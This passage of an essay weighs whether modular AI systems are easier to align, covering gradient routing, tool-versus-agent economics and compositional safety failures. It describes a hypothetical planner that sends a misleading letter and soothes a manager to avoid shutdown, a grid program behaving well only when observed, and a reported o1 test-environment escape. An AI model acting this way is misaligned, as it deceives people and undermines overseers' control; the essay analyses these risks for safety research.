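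A more basic doubt is whether a learner that starts with almost no knowledge would learn well. AlphaGo Zero did, but it learned only Go. Language models needed a vast amount of text, and the networks that Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained needed simpler tasks too to learn a hard one. If a fast learner needs many good assumptions about the world, the smallest system that passes Drexler's test may still know a great deal. Drexler also conceded that people could join safe specialists into a risky system, so this last step needs its own safeguards.

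### Training for one task at a time

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways of making AI good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers train systems for each task, much as engineers had to design a separate way to apply electricity to each job. In the generalisation-based approach, a system does new tasks with little or no training on them, by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict the next word but that did very well on many other language tasks.

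Task-based training leaves less room for surprises because developers can test a system on the same kind of situation in which people will use it. Suppose a program inspects parts in a factory, and testers run it on 3,000 parts chosen at random without finding a mistake. If it really failed on one part in a thousand, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the testers can be fairly confident that it fails less often than that. The calculation assumes that future parts will resemble the tested ones. A factory can make sure of that, and can test the program again whenever the parts change. But people value a general system precisely because it can do things nobody trained or tested it to do, and a clean record on old tasks says much less about new ones.

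A narrow system also limits the harm from a wrong goal. If training accidentally teaches a factory's fault-finding program to please the people who check its work instead of finding faults, the damage stays in the factory. A general system with the same flaw would bring it to every job it was given, including jobs where nobody can check the answers.

Ngo himself doubted that the task-based approach would work for every job. He expected it to work well where data is plentiful, as in driving, and perhaps for most of the tasks in medicine or law. But a chief executive has to set strategy, choose whom to hire and write speeches, and every decision depends on the company, its rivals and the state of the world. There are far too few chief executives to supply the training examples, and the job is too broad to simulate. Ngo thought that systems able to generalise would learn to do such jobs before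 task-based systems did. General models have since overtaken specialised systems in programming contests and mathematics, even though data is plentiful there, which suggests that, if anything, he overestimated the task-based approach. Developers may therefore find it hardest to use the safer, task-based training for the jobs in which mistakes do the most harm.

His distinction is also a matter of degree. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, but its testers made it play opponents with different styles. Playing itself and playing those opponents could count as one task or two. A developer who defines tasks broadly enough can describe almost any system as task-based, so the safety benefit depends on how closely the system's training matches its use.

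### Knowledge that people can remove

Knowledge that helps a scientist develop a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. The simplest remedy is to filter dangerous text out of the training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33% relative to the level of random guessing, and it kept its useful abilities. But filtering removes the knowledge for everyone. If the knowledge were in a separate module, a company could remove that module for the public and keep it for trusted researchers.

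The experiments on trained networks showed that such a module is hard to find after training. Gradient routing creates one in advance. Normally, every piece of training text can adjust every weight in a network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) reserved part of the network for one subject and let text about that subject adjust mainly that part. After training, they deleted the reserved part.

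The method can work even when some of the relevant text is unlabelled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues sent only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal signals, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. Their explanation, which they call absorption, is that once the reserved part has learned something useful, it also helps with related text that nobody labelled. The rest of the network then makes fewer mistakes on that text, so training pushes it less to learn the subject itself.

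Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed only 20 terms related to viruses, such as "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of virology text, so they repaired it with a little extra training on ordinary text. Then they tried to bring the virology back by training the model on two examples. After that, the typical probability it gave the correct next word was about 17% lower than before on virology text and 3% lower on ordinary text. Despite the larger drop on virology text, the model may still know a lot of virology.

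*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with Anthropic, improved the method. Its version, selective gradient masking, sorts the training text into three groups. Text that is clearly about the dangerous subject updates only the reserved weights. Text that is clearly about something else is processed with the reserved weights switched off, so the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains all the weights as usual.

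They tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. The reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. After they deleted it, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained with a strict filter, which removed those subjects as well. The loss in general ability was equivalent to using about 5% or 6% less computing in training.

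Removing knowledge from a model does little good if someone can easily restore it, so Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text it took to retrain each model to the level of one that had kept its biology knowledge.

| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Scrambling it after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
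| Filtering out related subjects too | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took about two thirds of that amount.

The main advantage over filtering is a greater tolerance for mislabelled text. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. In a separate experiment, they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. The unlabelled Spanish came to 144 million tokens, but the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million. Less Spanish leaked through in larger models than in smaller ones, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

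These models are tiny by current standards, too small for tests of dangerous abilities to give meaningful results. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) went further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using several modules of dangerous knowledge that a company can switch on or off separately. In models of up to 5 billion weights, they found evidence that one model could replace several models, each trained with a different kind of dangerous data left out. Anthropic had not used the method in its products.

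*FlexOlmo*, by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), separates its modules more thoroughly, because different people can train them on data they never share. It was designed for owners of private data, but the same structure could isolate hazardous data. Each owner starts with the same public model, freezes it and attaches a new expert. The owner then trains only the expert and a short list of numbers that a router uses to decide when to use it. Engineers build the full system by combining the experts and stacking their lists to make the router. To remove a data set, they take out its expert. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks.

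The separation made the model somewhat less capable. A version with four experts averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, trained on all the data at once using about twice the compute, scored 51.5. With equal compute and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3, slightly below the modular one. Removing an expert removes only what the model learned from that expert's data. If the public model was already trained on web text about viruses, removing a virology expert leaves that knowledge in place.

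Users can get around all these methods by supplying the missing knowledge themselves. Shilov and colleagues expect a model without its biology module to be vulnerable to someone who pastes the dangerous information into a request. A model with a search engine might find the information, and a sufficiently good reasoner might work it out. Removing a module therefore provides less protection when the rest of the system is more general.

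Removing knowledge also limits what a system can do but doesn't change what it tries to do. A small experiment by Cloud and colleagues is more relevant to alignment. They trained a program to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which they wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. They could see which one it reached in only some runs, and the program could tell which runs those were. Under ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost in those runs and to go to a nearby ghost in the others.

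They then gave the program two modules. In runs they could see, reaching the diamond trained only one module and reaching the ghost trained only the other. Afterwards they used the diamond module alone. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as programs trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight. The modules separated two aims, so people could keep the one they wanted. But reaching a diamond and reaching a ghost are much easier to separate than aims such as honesty and flattery, which may use nearly all the same skills. The method also needs the remaining module to behave sensibly by itself, which won't always happen.

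### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, argued that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. AlphaFold is extremely good at its task, but it is narrow and does nothing until someone runs it. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent, but it leaves every action to a person. Aguirre thought that people could get most of the benefits of AI from systems that lack at least one of the three properties, and that they should not build systems with all three until they know how to control them.

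He wanted governments to limit the computing power companies use to train and run AI, and to make developers legally responsible for harm. The rules would be strictest for systems that combine all three properties and lighter for those that don't. This would give companies a reason to build bounded tools even if a general agent were more convenient.

The proposal suits modular systems well in one respect. A hospital could use a general model to discuss a case, a narrow one to read the scans and a simple program to book the operating theatre, while a doctor decides what happens next. If any of these three fails, it lacks either the breadth or the freedom to make the failure much worse. Replacing the doctor with a program that passes messages between the three would make the system more autonomous without changing the models. Regulators would therefore have to examine how people connect the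 parts, which can change in an afternoon.

A limit on computing power doesn't solve this problem, because a connecting program may need very little. The limit would also weaken as developers learned to do more with the same computing power. By late 2026 the leading models already had all three properties to a large degree, since they could work without help on software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Aguirre's line is still useful for deciding which systems need the most caution, but developers have already begun to cross it, and they have strong commercial reasons to turn tools into agents.

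### Failures that appear while they are small

The last argument is that if a system gains one module at a time, its first serious failures should come when it can still do only a few things. People could then find the cause, fix it and apply the lesson to the next module. In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod predicted slower progress in an ensemble world, which fits this argument, but drew no conclusion about safety. With a general core, one improvement might make a system better at persuasion, programming and planning at once, before anyone had seen it fail at any of them.

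This is a good argument if early failures are visible and resemble later ones. The program in the grid behaved well whenever its trainers could see it, so a longer trial under observation would have falsely reassured them. Some failures also appear only above a certain level of ability. A chess module cannot deceive an auditor, so years of experience with it would teach people little about a planner that can.

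A system that grows one module at a time may still grow quickly. Suppose that the first new module takes 60 days to build, and that each module helps to build the next, which takes 10% less time. The thirty-first module then takes under three days. At that point, developers who need a week to investigate a failure would be adding modules faster than they could learn from them.

The hardest case for the argument is a new integrator that joins many existing modules at once. Even if each module had a long record without problems, general ability could appear as soon as somebody connected them. *FlexOlmo* is a modest example. The best of its eight models, the public one, averaged 42.4 across a wide range of tests, while the joined system averaged 51.3 without further training. On one difficult exam, the highest score of any single model was 27.0, and the joined system scored 34.0. Testing the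 models separately could not have revealed that improvement.

But these experts had each been trained to work with the same frozen public model, which prepared them to be combined. In a smaller trial, a system whose experts had not been trained this way scored 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full design and 36.9 for the public model alone. Combining unprepared modules therefore added very little, which makes a sudden jump less likely when the parts are networks that different teams built for different purposes. The result is less reassuring about AI agents, because they can already exchange messages in ordinary language, and shared standards for connecting them make them even easier to combine.

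Developers can do something about this by adding the integrator first, while the modules are few and weak, so that failures involving several parts can also appear early. Yudkowsky's "complete but imbecilic mind", which he proposed as a way to build intelligence, would have this advantage. Developers would lose most of it if they perfected forty modules separately and then connected them.

Developers have fewer new combinations to test at once if they add the integrator before the other modules. Suppose a dangerous ability might come from any three modules working together. Forty modules contain 9,880 sets of three, and adding the integrator last makes all of them possible at once. If the integrator comes first, the tenth module adds 36 new sets, the twentieth adds 171 and the fortieth adds 741. Each module still adds more testing than the one before, but developers can test after each addition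 and stop adding modules when there are too many new sets to check.

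## The case that modular systems would be as hard to align, or harder

Critics of modular AI mostly accept that a narrow module is easier to control than a general agent. But they object that people rarely want one module by itself. Something has to coordinate the modules, and the critics expect the problems of a general agent to return once it does.

### A forecaster, a writer and a planner

Suppose a company needs a town council's approval for a new warehouse and gives the job to a system with three modules. The forecaster estimates how likely an event is. The writer produces letters on request. The planner, which is the integrator, takes a goal, lists possible actions, uses the forecaster to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and carries out the one with the highest estimate.

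The planner orders 500 letters to the council and asks the forecaster about each. With the best honest letter, the chance of approval is 45%. Another letter gives the false impression that the only alternative site is contaminated, and raises the chance to 70%, so the planner sends that one. The writer may hardly ever produce anything misleading. But even if only one letter in 100 is misleading, the chance that a batch of 500 contains at least one is

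1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and if misleading letters work better, the planner will pick them out.

The forecaster also estimates a 20% chance that the company's manager will switch the system off before the council votes. That cuts the chance of success to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. A soothing letter to the manager would reduce the risk of a shutdown to 5% and raise the chance of success to 66.5%. The planner therefore sends that too, although nobody gave it the goal of staying switched on. The same calculation would lead the planner to send the letter for almost any goal that takes a while to achieve, which is the standard reason for expecting general agents to resist control.

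Carlsmith (2021) examined this worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The systems that concern him have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as persuasion or political strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. In the warehouse example, the writer could supply the first property, the planner the second and the forecaster the third, so the three together could form a system of the kind Carlsmith describes even though no single module is one. Since Carlsmith requires superiority only at "some set of tasks", such a system could be dangerous well before it was an AGI.

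The planner in this example just makes a list and picks the item with the highest number. Its power comes from what it can call and what it is allowed to do. Simple methods such as Hedge showed that an integrator might need very little intelligence, but a simple integrator isn't necessarily safe.

*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* discusses an imaginary medical AI that gives a patient a report so horrifying that he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. One contributor thought a tool would tend to work out its answer separately from how to present it, so it wouldn't choose words for their effect on the reader. The forecaster and the writer are separate in this way until the planner uses the forecaster to select the writer's output, and then the system does choose words for their effect.

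Restricting the planner to giving advice helps, but perhaps less than it seems. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this without wanting power. The owner can still refuse, but may not want to if the tool's advice has usually been good.

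Defenders of modular systems can reasonably reply that all requests in the example pass between modules, so the company can record them, and a question about when the manager might switch the system off would stand out. In a single network, the same calculation might leave no readable trace. The company could also stop the forecaster from answering questions about the manager, but it would have to anticipate less obvious questions, such as whether the project will still be running in June.

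The goal matters too. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* raises the possibility that the usual argument that AI would seek power applies only weakly to the goals advanced AI is likely to have. If the company told the planner to spend an hour on one letter and then stop, the planner would gain nothing by soothing the manager. But many of the jobs people most want to hand over take much longer.

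### Competition between tools and agents

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could stay safe by remaining a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide. Most software can calculate the best action without carrying it out. A warehouse company that followed this advice would have a person read every letter before it went out.

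Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use tools will lose to people who use agents. One reason is that human approval takes time. It might take up 10% of the time a job needs, for example, with AI doing the rest.

| Speed of the AI's part | Time for the whole job | Share spent on approval |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 100% | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 19% | 53% |
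| 100 times faster | 10.9% | 92% |

With a human approval step, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. A rival who drops that step gets the full benefit of a faster AI, so the pressure to remove people grows as the AI improves.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly chose between moves the program suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern's essay, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess suits Gwern's argument unusually well because the program and the player have exactly the same goal. A person who approves letters to a council is partly there to notice when the system is pursuing the wrong goal, and that job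 is still necessary if the system plans faster or better.

Gwern's more original argument is that agents also learn better. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. From 1,000 tests at random temperatures, it could usually find the answer to within a degree or two. If it could choose each temperature, it would start at 500 degrees, see whether the material failed, and keep halving the remaining range. It would then need only ten tests to find the answer to within about a degree. Similarly, the original AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

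This argument stretches the meaning of "agent." Gwern counts it as an action when a network decides which part of a picture to examine, but choosing the next experiment to run in a furnace doesn't give a program plans for anything beyond those experiments. A critic who worked in high-frequency trading made a similar point. The critic wrote that the industry's programs were among the most autonomous in use but were tightly limited in what they could do, and that there was a wide range of possibilities between giving advice and acting with full autonomy. Other critics argued that most of an AI's intelligence would come from predicting fixed data, with the agent as a thin layer on top. They may be right about where the intelligence comes from, but a thin layer is easy to add. In June 2020, within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's language model, somebody had connected it to a command line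 and tried to make it act by itself.

One of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument for existential risk is that people will have strong incentives to build agents that plan. That step would fail if specialised systems that don't plan could do the same work. Carlsmith considers three reasons why the step might hold. Planning agents may be more useful. They may be the easiest thing to build with the techniques available, even for work that doesn't strictly need them. Or planning may develop as a by-product when developers train a system for sophisticated tasks.

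How far specialists could replace agents then depends on the job. Predicting a protein's shape needs no plan, since the task is over once the answer arrives. Running a drug trial means reacting for years to patients, regulators and rivals. A company could divide the trial among specialised services, but a person or program would have to decide what each should do next. The company could avoid the human bottleneck in Gwern's table by giving those decisions to a program, but that program would be a planner.

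Events up to late 2026 fit Gwern's economic argument well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models into agents because customers want them. It also describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of a test environment to fix tests that weren't working. One such incident is weak evidence of a general drive, but it shows a model making a plan its developers had not asked for, as in the by-product case Carlsmith describes. It would also make little sense to give the 27-hour tasks in METR's measurements to a tool that waited for approval at every step. And when OpenAI's router gave free users slower but better answers, fewer of them came back, so even modest delays lose users.

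Specialised systems also remain in use, mostly as tools that agents call. A general model still needs AlphaFold to get an accurate protein structure and Lean to check a long proof. The specialised systems therefore do part of the agents' work without replacing the agents, roughly as in the warehouse example.

None of this is specific to modular designs. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that anybody who can build an aligned AGI can probably build a misaligned agent the same way, with or without tools as components, so the danger is no reason to abandon research on tools. That seems right. Competition can lead developers to remove the safeguards from any design, and this is an argument against modular systems only if their safety depends on a human who slows them down. A narrow agent with a fixed budget and a short list of permitted actions might lose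 very little by competing.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models that can plan but don't act are mostly harmless, but that an agent could use all that planning ability as soon as it arrived. It concludes that developers might do better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first influential agents have less planning ability to draw on. The reasoning resembles the case for adding an integrator while the modules are still weak, but it is much riskier as advice to a whole industry, because developers could easily speed up work on agents without slowing down work on planning tools.

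### Systems that grow until nobody understands them

In a 2017 online argument about AlphaGo Zero, one commenter considered whether the first AGI might be a complicated kludge, a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. Such a system might be slow and expensive at first, which would give people more time, but the commenter still thought it a very likely route to the destruction of the world. The commenter argued that aligning a system probably requires understanding its core algorithms, how it breaks problems into smaller ones, and what each part contributes to the result.

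Systems built by adding one part after another are prone to failing even when each part works as designed. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused an old switch, and on the eighth server that switch still activated a trading function nobody had used for years. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, although each piece of code did what somebody had once designed it to do. In his essay, Gwern mentions the same disaster as an example of why people struggle to step in when a fast system goes wrong.

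The usual reply is that engineers manage complexity with documented interfaces, which specify how a part receives requests and returns results. A programmer who uses a payment service needs to know what to send and what will come back, but can ignore the thousands of lines of code in between. If modules communicate only through interfaces, people can check each one against its documentation and replace it without studying the others. Knight's failure partly supports this reply, since engineers following good practice would have removed the dead code and given the new function its own switch.

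But documentation describes the form of a message much better than the reasons for it. In the warehouse example, the planner sends the writer a valid request for a letter and gets a valid letter back, so to find the problem, somebody has to understand why the planner requested that letter.

Some modules are also too large to understand even with perfect labels. *Goal understand intelligence* discusses a world model, the part of a system that represents how things are and how they change. Any adequate world model is huge, so labelling its smallest pieces doesn't make the whole readable. If a forecaster's model had 100 million labelled entries and an inspector spent ten seconds on each, reading them once would take about 32 years without a break. Labelled entries would still be a big improvement on today's networks, whose internal structure people mostly have to guess at. *Goal understand intelligence*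 also suggests looking for general properties that make a world model easier to understand, much as some ways of writing a program make it easier to read regardless of what it does.

The commenter compared modular systems with a relatively simple AGI that its builders understood, but no such AGI exists. The leading systems of 2026 are built around a large network that their makers only partly understand. A collection of modules that exchange readable messages may well be easier to study than such a network. The worst case is a kludge whose parts are themselves large networks, because its engineers would face the problem of understanding the network inside each part as well as Knight's problem between the parts. Most current agents are of this kind, since they combine a general model with memory, tools and other models.

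### Goals that belong to no part

Roman Leventov estimated in 2023 that fewer than a hundred kinds of part might be enough for AGI. He argued, adapting an idea of Anatoly Levenchuk's, that it is pointless to discuss the values of a "core" AI apart from the tools and specialised components around it, especially as these change quickly, just as it is pointless to discuss a person's values apart from their education and surroundings. He thought that aligning and understanding every component would not be enough to show that the whole system was aligned.

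Suppose a news site uses one module to write headlines, a second to measure which ones people click on, and a third to give more space to whatever has been popular. Angry headlines get more clicks, so they gradually fill the site. The editor bans 50 inflammatory words, but a month later the headlines are just as angry and use different words. Inspecting each module separately would not reveal an aim of producing angry headlines, because no module represents anger. Yet the system produces the same result in a new way when someone blocks the old one, which is much of what people mean by a goal.

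Other bad results are just side effects. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. One route has its narrow road first and the other has it last. The drivers split evenly, so the journey takes

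20 + 45 = 65 minutes

Then the town opens a link, which takes no time to cross, so that drivers can use both narrow roads. At first that would take only 40 minutes. But when everybody does it, the journey takes

40 + 40 = 80 minutes

and a driver who goes back to one of the old routes needs 85. A navigation app that gave each driver the fastest route would bring about this result while every answer it gave was correct. Nothing in the system is working to keep the journey long, though, and if the town closes the link the delay disappears.

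Engineers can fix a side effect by removing its cause, but if the system is pursuing an outcome, they have to find the loop that keeps restoring it. On the news site, that loop runs from the clicks back to the headlines. Engineers can test whether the system is pursuing an outcome by blocking it and watching whether it comes back.

Leventov is right that the parts can't be judged entirely in isolation, but "pointless" goes too far. If the headline writer never produced headlines that stir up anger, however many clicks they would get, the loop would have nothing to amplify. A core model with firm standards limits what the system around it can do, at least while the system depends on that model. This protection is incomplete, because a planner might split a bad task into requests that each look innocent, or send it to a module with weaker standards.

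He also thought that if general ability comes from a fast-changing mixture of parts, limits on computing power will not hold it back for long, and governments should focus more on who can get the training data that makes systems competent. This approach would work for specialist systems that depend on rare data, such as hospital records, but it would do little about the news site, which needs only its own readers' clicks.

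### Whether a domain can be cut out

Much of the hope for modular alignment depends on leaving dangerous abilities out. Ruthenis, who thinks general intelligence is a mechanism that a system either has or lacks, denied that this could work for a general reasoner. He wrote that building an AGI that could engineer nanotechnology but couldn't deceive was as impossible as building one that could drive red cars but not blue ones. Inventing new technology and deceiving somebody both require a system to form ideas nobody has taught it and make plans with them. If engineers deleted whatever the system used for deception, it could build a replacement, and if they removed its ability to build replacements, it would no longer be a general intelligence.

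One commenter objected that mathematicians have higher rates of diagnosed autism than the general population. Autism can make it harder to work out what other people are thinking, so being very good at abstract reasoning apparently doesn't guarantee being equally good at social reasoning. The comparison is loose, because autistic people can deceive and plan like anybody else. Brain damage is a clearer example of a large gap between abilities, since the three men who lost their grasp of grammar after strokes could still do arithmetic.

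Ruthenis partly answered this by imagining an AGI that can rewrite its own mental routines, and a second AGI whose only purpose is to delete the routine for perfect programming whenever the first one creates it. The pair would have a permanent gap in its abilities, although the first AGI alone would have none. He thought people were similar, with a fully general ability that can't change certain regions of the mind. This protects his theory, but it also means that a general reasoner can have a lasting gap if something maintains it. In his example, the second AGI maintains the gap, and somebody would have to align that AGI.

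People who lack a mental skill often find ways around it. Someone who can't recognise faces may identify colleagues by their voices, hair or walk, which is slower and leads to more mistakes but does much of what recognising faces would do. A general AI without a module for persuasion might likewise work out how to persuade people from what it knows about them. It would probably be clumsy at first, which could help a lot, because clumsy attempts are easier to catch.

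Whether two abilities are like red and blue cars must depend on how much they share. Engineering and deception both require planning, but deception also requires facts about particular people, including what they believe and what they would accept as evidence. A system for pure mathematics could do without those facts. Ruthenis accepted that mathematical problems often don't refer to physical reality, whereas engineering problems do, so an engineering system has to know a lot about the world before it starts.

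The experiments on removable knowledge count against the claim that removing part of a model must ruin the rest. The network whose knowledge of biology was removed kept most of its other abilities. Ruthenis could reply that so small a model was never a general reasoner, and that biology is a body of facts, whereas deception is a use of reasoning. A better test would be to remove as much as possible of a leading model's ability to predict what people believe, then give it new engineering problems. If it solved them as well as the unmodified model, the red and blue cars would be a poor comparison. The researchers would then need to let it interact with people for a while, with memory and tools, and see how much of the missing ability it recovered.

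## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Developers who kept a dangerous ability out of every module would still have to find out whether the modules could supply it together. Some people therefore think that modular design changes the kind of problem alignment is, from one about what a single mind is trying to do to one about how the parts behave as a group. Tomašev and colleagues compare this second problem to governing a system rather than giving one agent the right values.

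### A leak that neither module can cause alone

Suppose a clinic has two modules. One reads patients' records and answers doctors' questions, but can't send anything outside the building. The other can send messages to any address, but can't open the records. Testers could run each one separately for a year without seeing a leak. Then the clinic connects them to send patients reminders, and somebody asks the system to send Mr Hall's test results to someone else's address. The first module retrieves the results and the second sends them, so the system leaks private data even though each module does its job.

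Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned this kind of case into a proof. In Spera's model, a system has a set of capabilities, and rules say which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Suppose the only rule is

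{read records, send messages} → {leak}

Each capability is safe alone, because the rule needs both. But

cl({read records, send messages}) = {read records, send messages, leak}

so two safe sets can form an unsafe one. This can't happen if every rule needs only one capability, because one of the parts could then have reached the forbidden result without the other.

The proof is very simple, as Spera acknowledges, and it shows only that such failures are possible. Spera also examined recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% of the tasks included steps that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, such as booking a flight, which requires both a date and a means of payment.

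If engineers know the rules, a program can work out the closure quickly, but nobody has a list of all the ways abilities can combine. Given the rules, a program can also quickly check whether a set is a minimal unsafe one, meaning that it is unsafe but becomes safe if it loses any member. It only has to compute the closure of the whole set and then of each version with one member missing. Spera mistakenly claims that this check is computationally hard. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be hard, because there may be so many. If a leak takes 20 steps and the system has two ways to do each, there are more than a million.

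Computer security has a less artificial example. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and they have several mechanisms for doing so. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) describes programs that are secure under each mechanism alone but insecure when a processor combines the mechanisms.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in AI agents whose memory, instructions and tools change with experience. They ran an agent with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three cases, each update left it able to do its task, and the two together caused a violation. In a simulated bank, 22 of 157 eligible pairs of updates failed. On two other benchmarks, the figures were 2 of 11 and 19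 of 1,243. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that can see certain bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Bob can then see the new account, which neither update alone would have allowed.

Checking every pair isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every pair within them was safe and none of the updates was an attack. The rates come from one medium-sized model on benchmarks designed to test safety, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the study's parts are memory, instructions and tools, so it is more direct evidence about modules than most experiments on teams of agents.

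### The arithmetic of many modules

Suppose a system has 100 modules, and each independently has a 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all of them are safe is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To raise that to 90%, developers would have to make each module safe with a probability of about 99.9%. They would then still have the interactions to check. A hundred modules form

(100 × 99) / 2 = 4,950

pairs. If each pair has only one chance in 1,000 of interacting dangerously, the chance that no pair does is

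0.999⁴⁹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.7%

and there are also 161,700 sets of three.

Many of these pairs will never interact, so the calculation is too pessimistic for most real systems. Connecting every module only to an integrator reduces the direct connections to 100. But modules can still interact indirectly, because the integrator can carry information from one to another, as in the clinic.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If the 100 modules are copies of one model, they may all have the same flaw. The average number of unsafe modules is one whether flaws are independent or shared, but if they are completely shared, there is a 99% chance that no module is unsafe and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy of a model becomes misaligned during a task, other copies are likely to become misaligned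 too, and recommends using different models as monitors.

Copies can also do badly together without any of them having a flaw. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning led similar agents to keep avoiding a road that had become the better choice. More than half of the 240 human participants had average journeys of under an hour, but no agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services, and they did much worse when given the same random number than when given different ones. In two of the models, the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, but those given the same number made the same choice at the same time and so left capacity unused. Testing one agent would not have revealed either problem.

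### Contracts between modules

Software engineers have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, and one of their best tools is the assume-guarantee contract. It states what a module needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what the module will do as long as the assumption holds (the guarantee). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount.

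To show that a whole system is safe, engineers have to establish that:

- each module keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds;
- the guarantees of other modules, or known facts about the outside world, make every assumption true;
- the guarantees together imply the safety property that the engineers want;
- the argument is not circular.

Guarantees between modules can be circular, which is easy to overlook. If each of two modules guarantees correct data only when the other's data are correct, both could produce nonsense forever without breaking either guarantee. Engineers avoid this by showing that both modules start with correct data, and that each one's next output will be correct if the other's outputs have been correct so far.

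In the clinic, the records module could guarantee that it labels all private text. The messaging module could assume that private text has a label, and guarantee never to send labelled text outside. Together these contracts prevent the leak. A summariser later added between the two modules might rewrite the text and drop the label, so it would need a contract too. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which sets out conditions for joining the security controls of AI agents, has a rule of this kind. It also lets an agent gain authority only through a separately authenticated grant.

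Contracts can save engineers a lot of work. In a chain of 100 modules, they check 100 modules and 99 connections instead of 4,950 pairs. Contracts also count against Spera's broadest conclusion, that a design whose parts people validate individually "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety". That is true if people test the parts only in isolation, but with contracts, engineers can examine one module at a time and also check that the modules' assumptions and guarantees fit together. Spera answers that contracts cover a fixed system and a property chosen in advance, whereas an AI system may keep acquiring capabilities.

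The method works for ordinary software. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) uses contracts for individual functions to check programs too large to check in one piece, and reports bugs found in real drivers. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (2026) proves that certain systems of simple communicating machines stay safe when joined through restricted gateways.

Contracts are much harder to apply to language models, because nobody can prove that a model will always meet its guarantee. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents one part at a time, and calls the use of contracts with such unpredictable outputs an open challenge. If a task passes through 20 modules and each independently meets its guarantee 99.9% of the time, at least one will fail in about 2% of tasks, or roughly 200 in every 10,000.

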